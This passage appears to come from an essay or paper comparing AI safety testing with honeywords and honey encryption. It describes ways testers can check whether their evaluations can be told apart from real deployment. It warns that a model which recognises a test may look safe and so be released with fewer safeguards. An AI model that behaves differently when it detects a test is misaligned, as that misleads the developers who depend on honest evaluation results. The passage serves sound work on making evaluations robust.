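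Testers can also check the assumptions. They can check whether deployment is stable by training a classifier to tell last month's real interactions from this month's. If it succeeds, tests that matched last month's use may already be out of date. They can check whether side information matters by giving a distinguisher extra facts that the model under test might know and measuring how much the distinguisher's accuracy improves. Huang and colleagues did much the same for honeywords by giving a simulated thief the user's other passwords.

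Honey encryption also has a fallback that AI tests lack. If its model of messages is poor, the thief still has to do all the work of breaking ordinary password-based encryption, so the user loses no protection. A developer who relies on a test that the AI model recognised can be worse off than one who ran no test, because the good result may persuade them to release the model with fewer safeguards.
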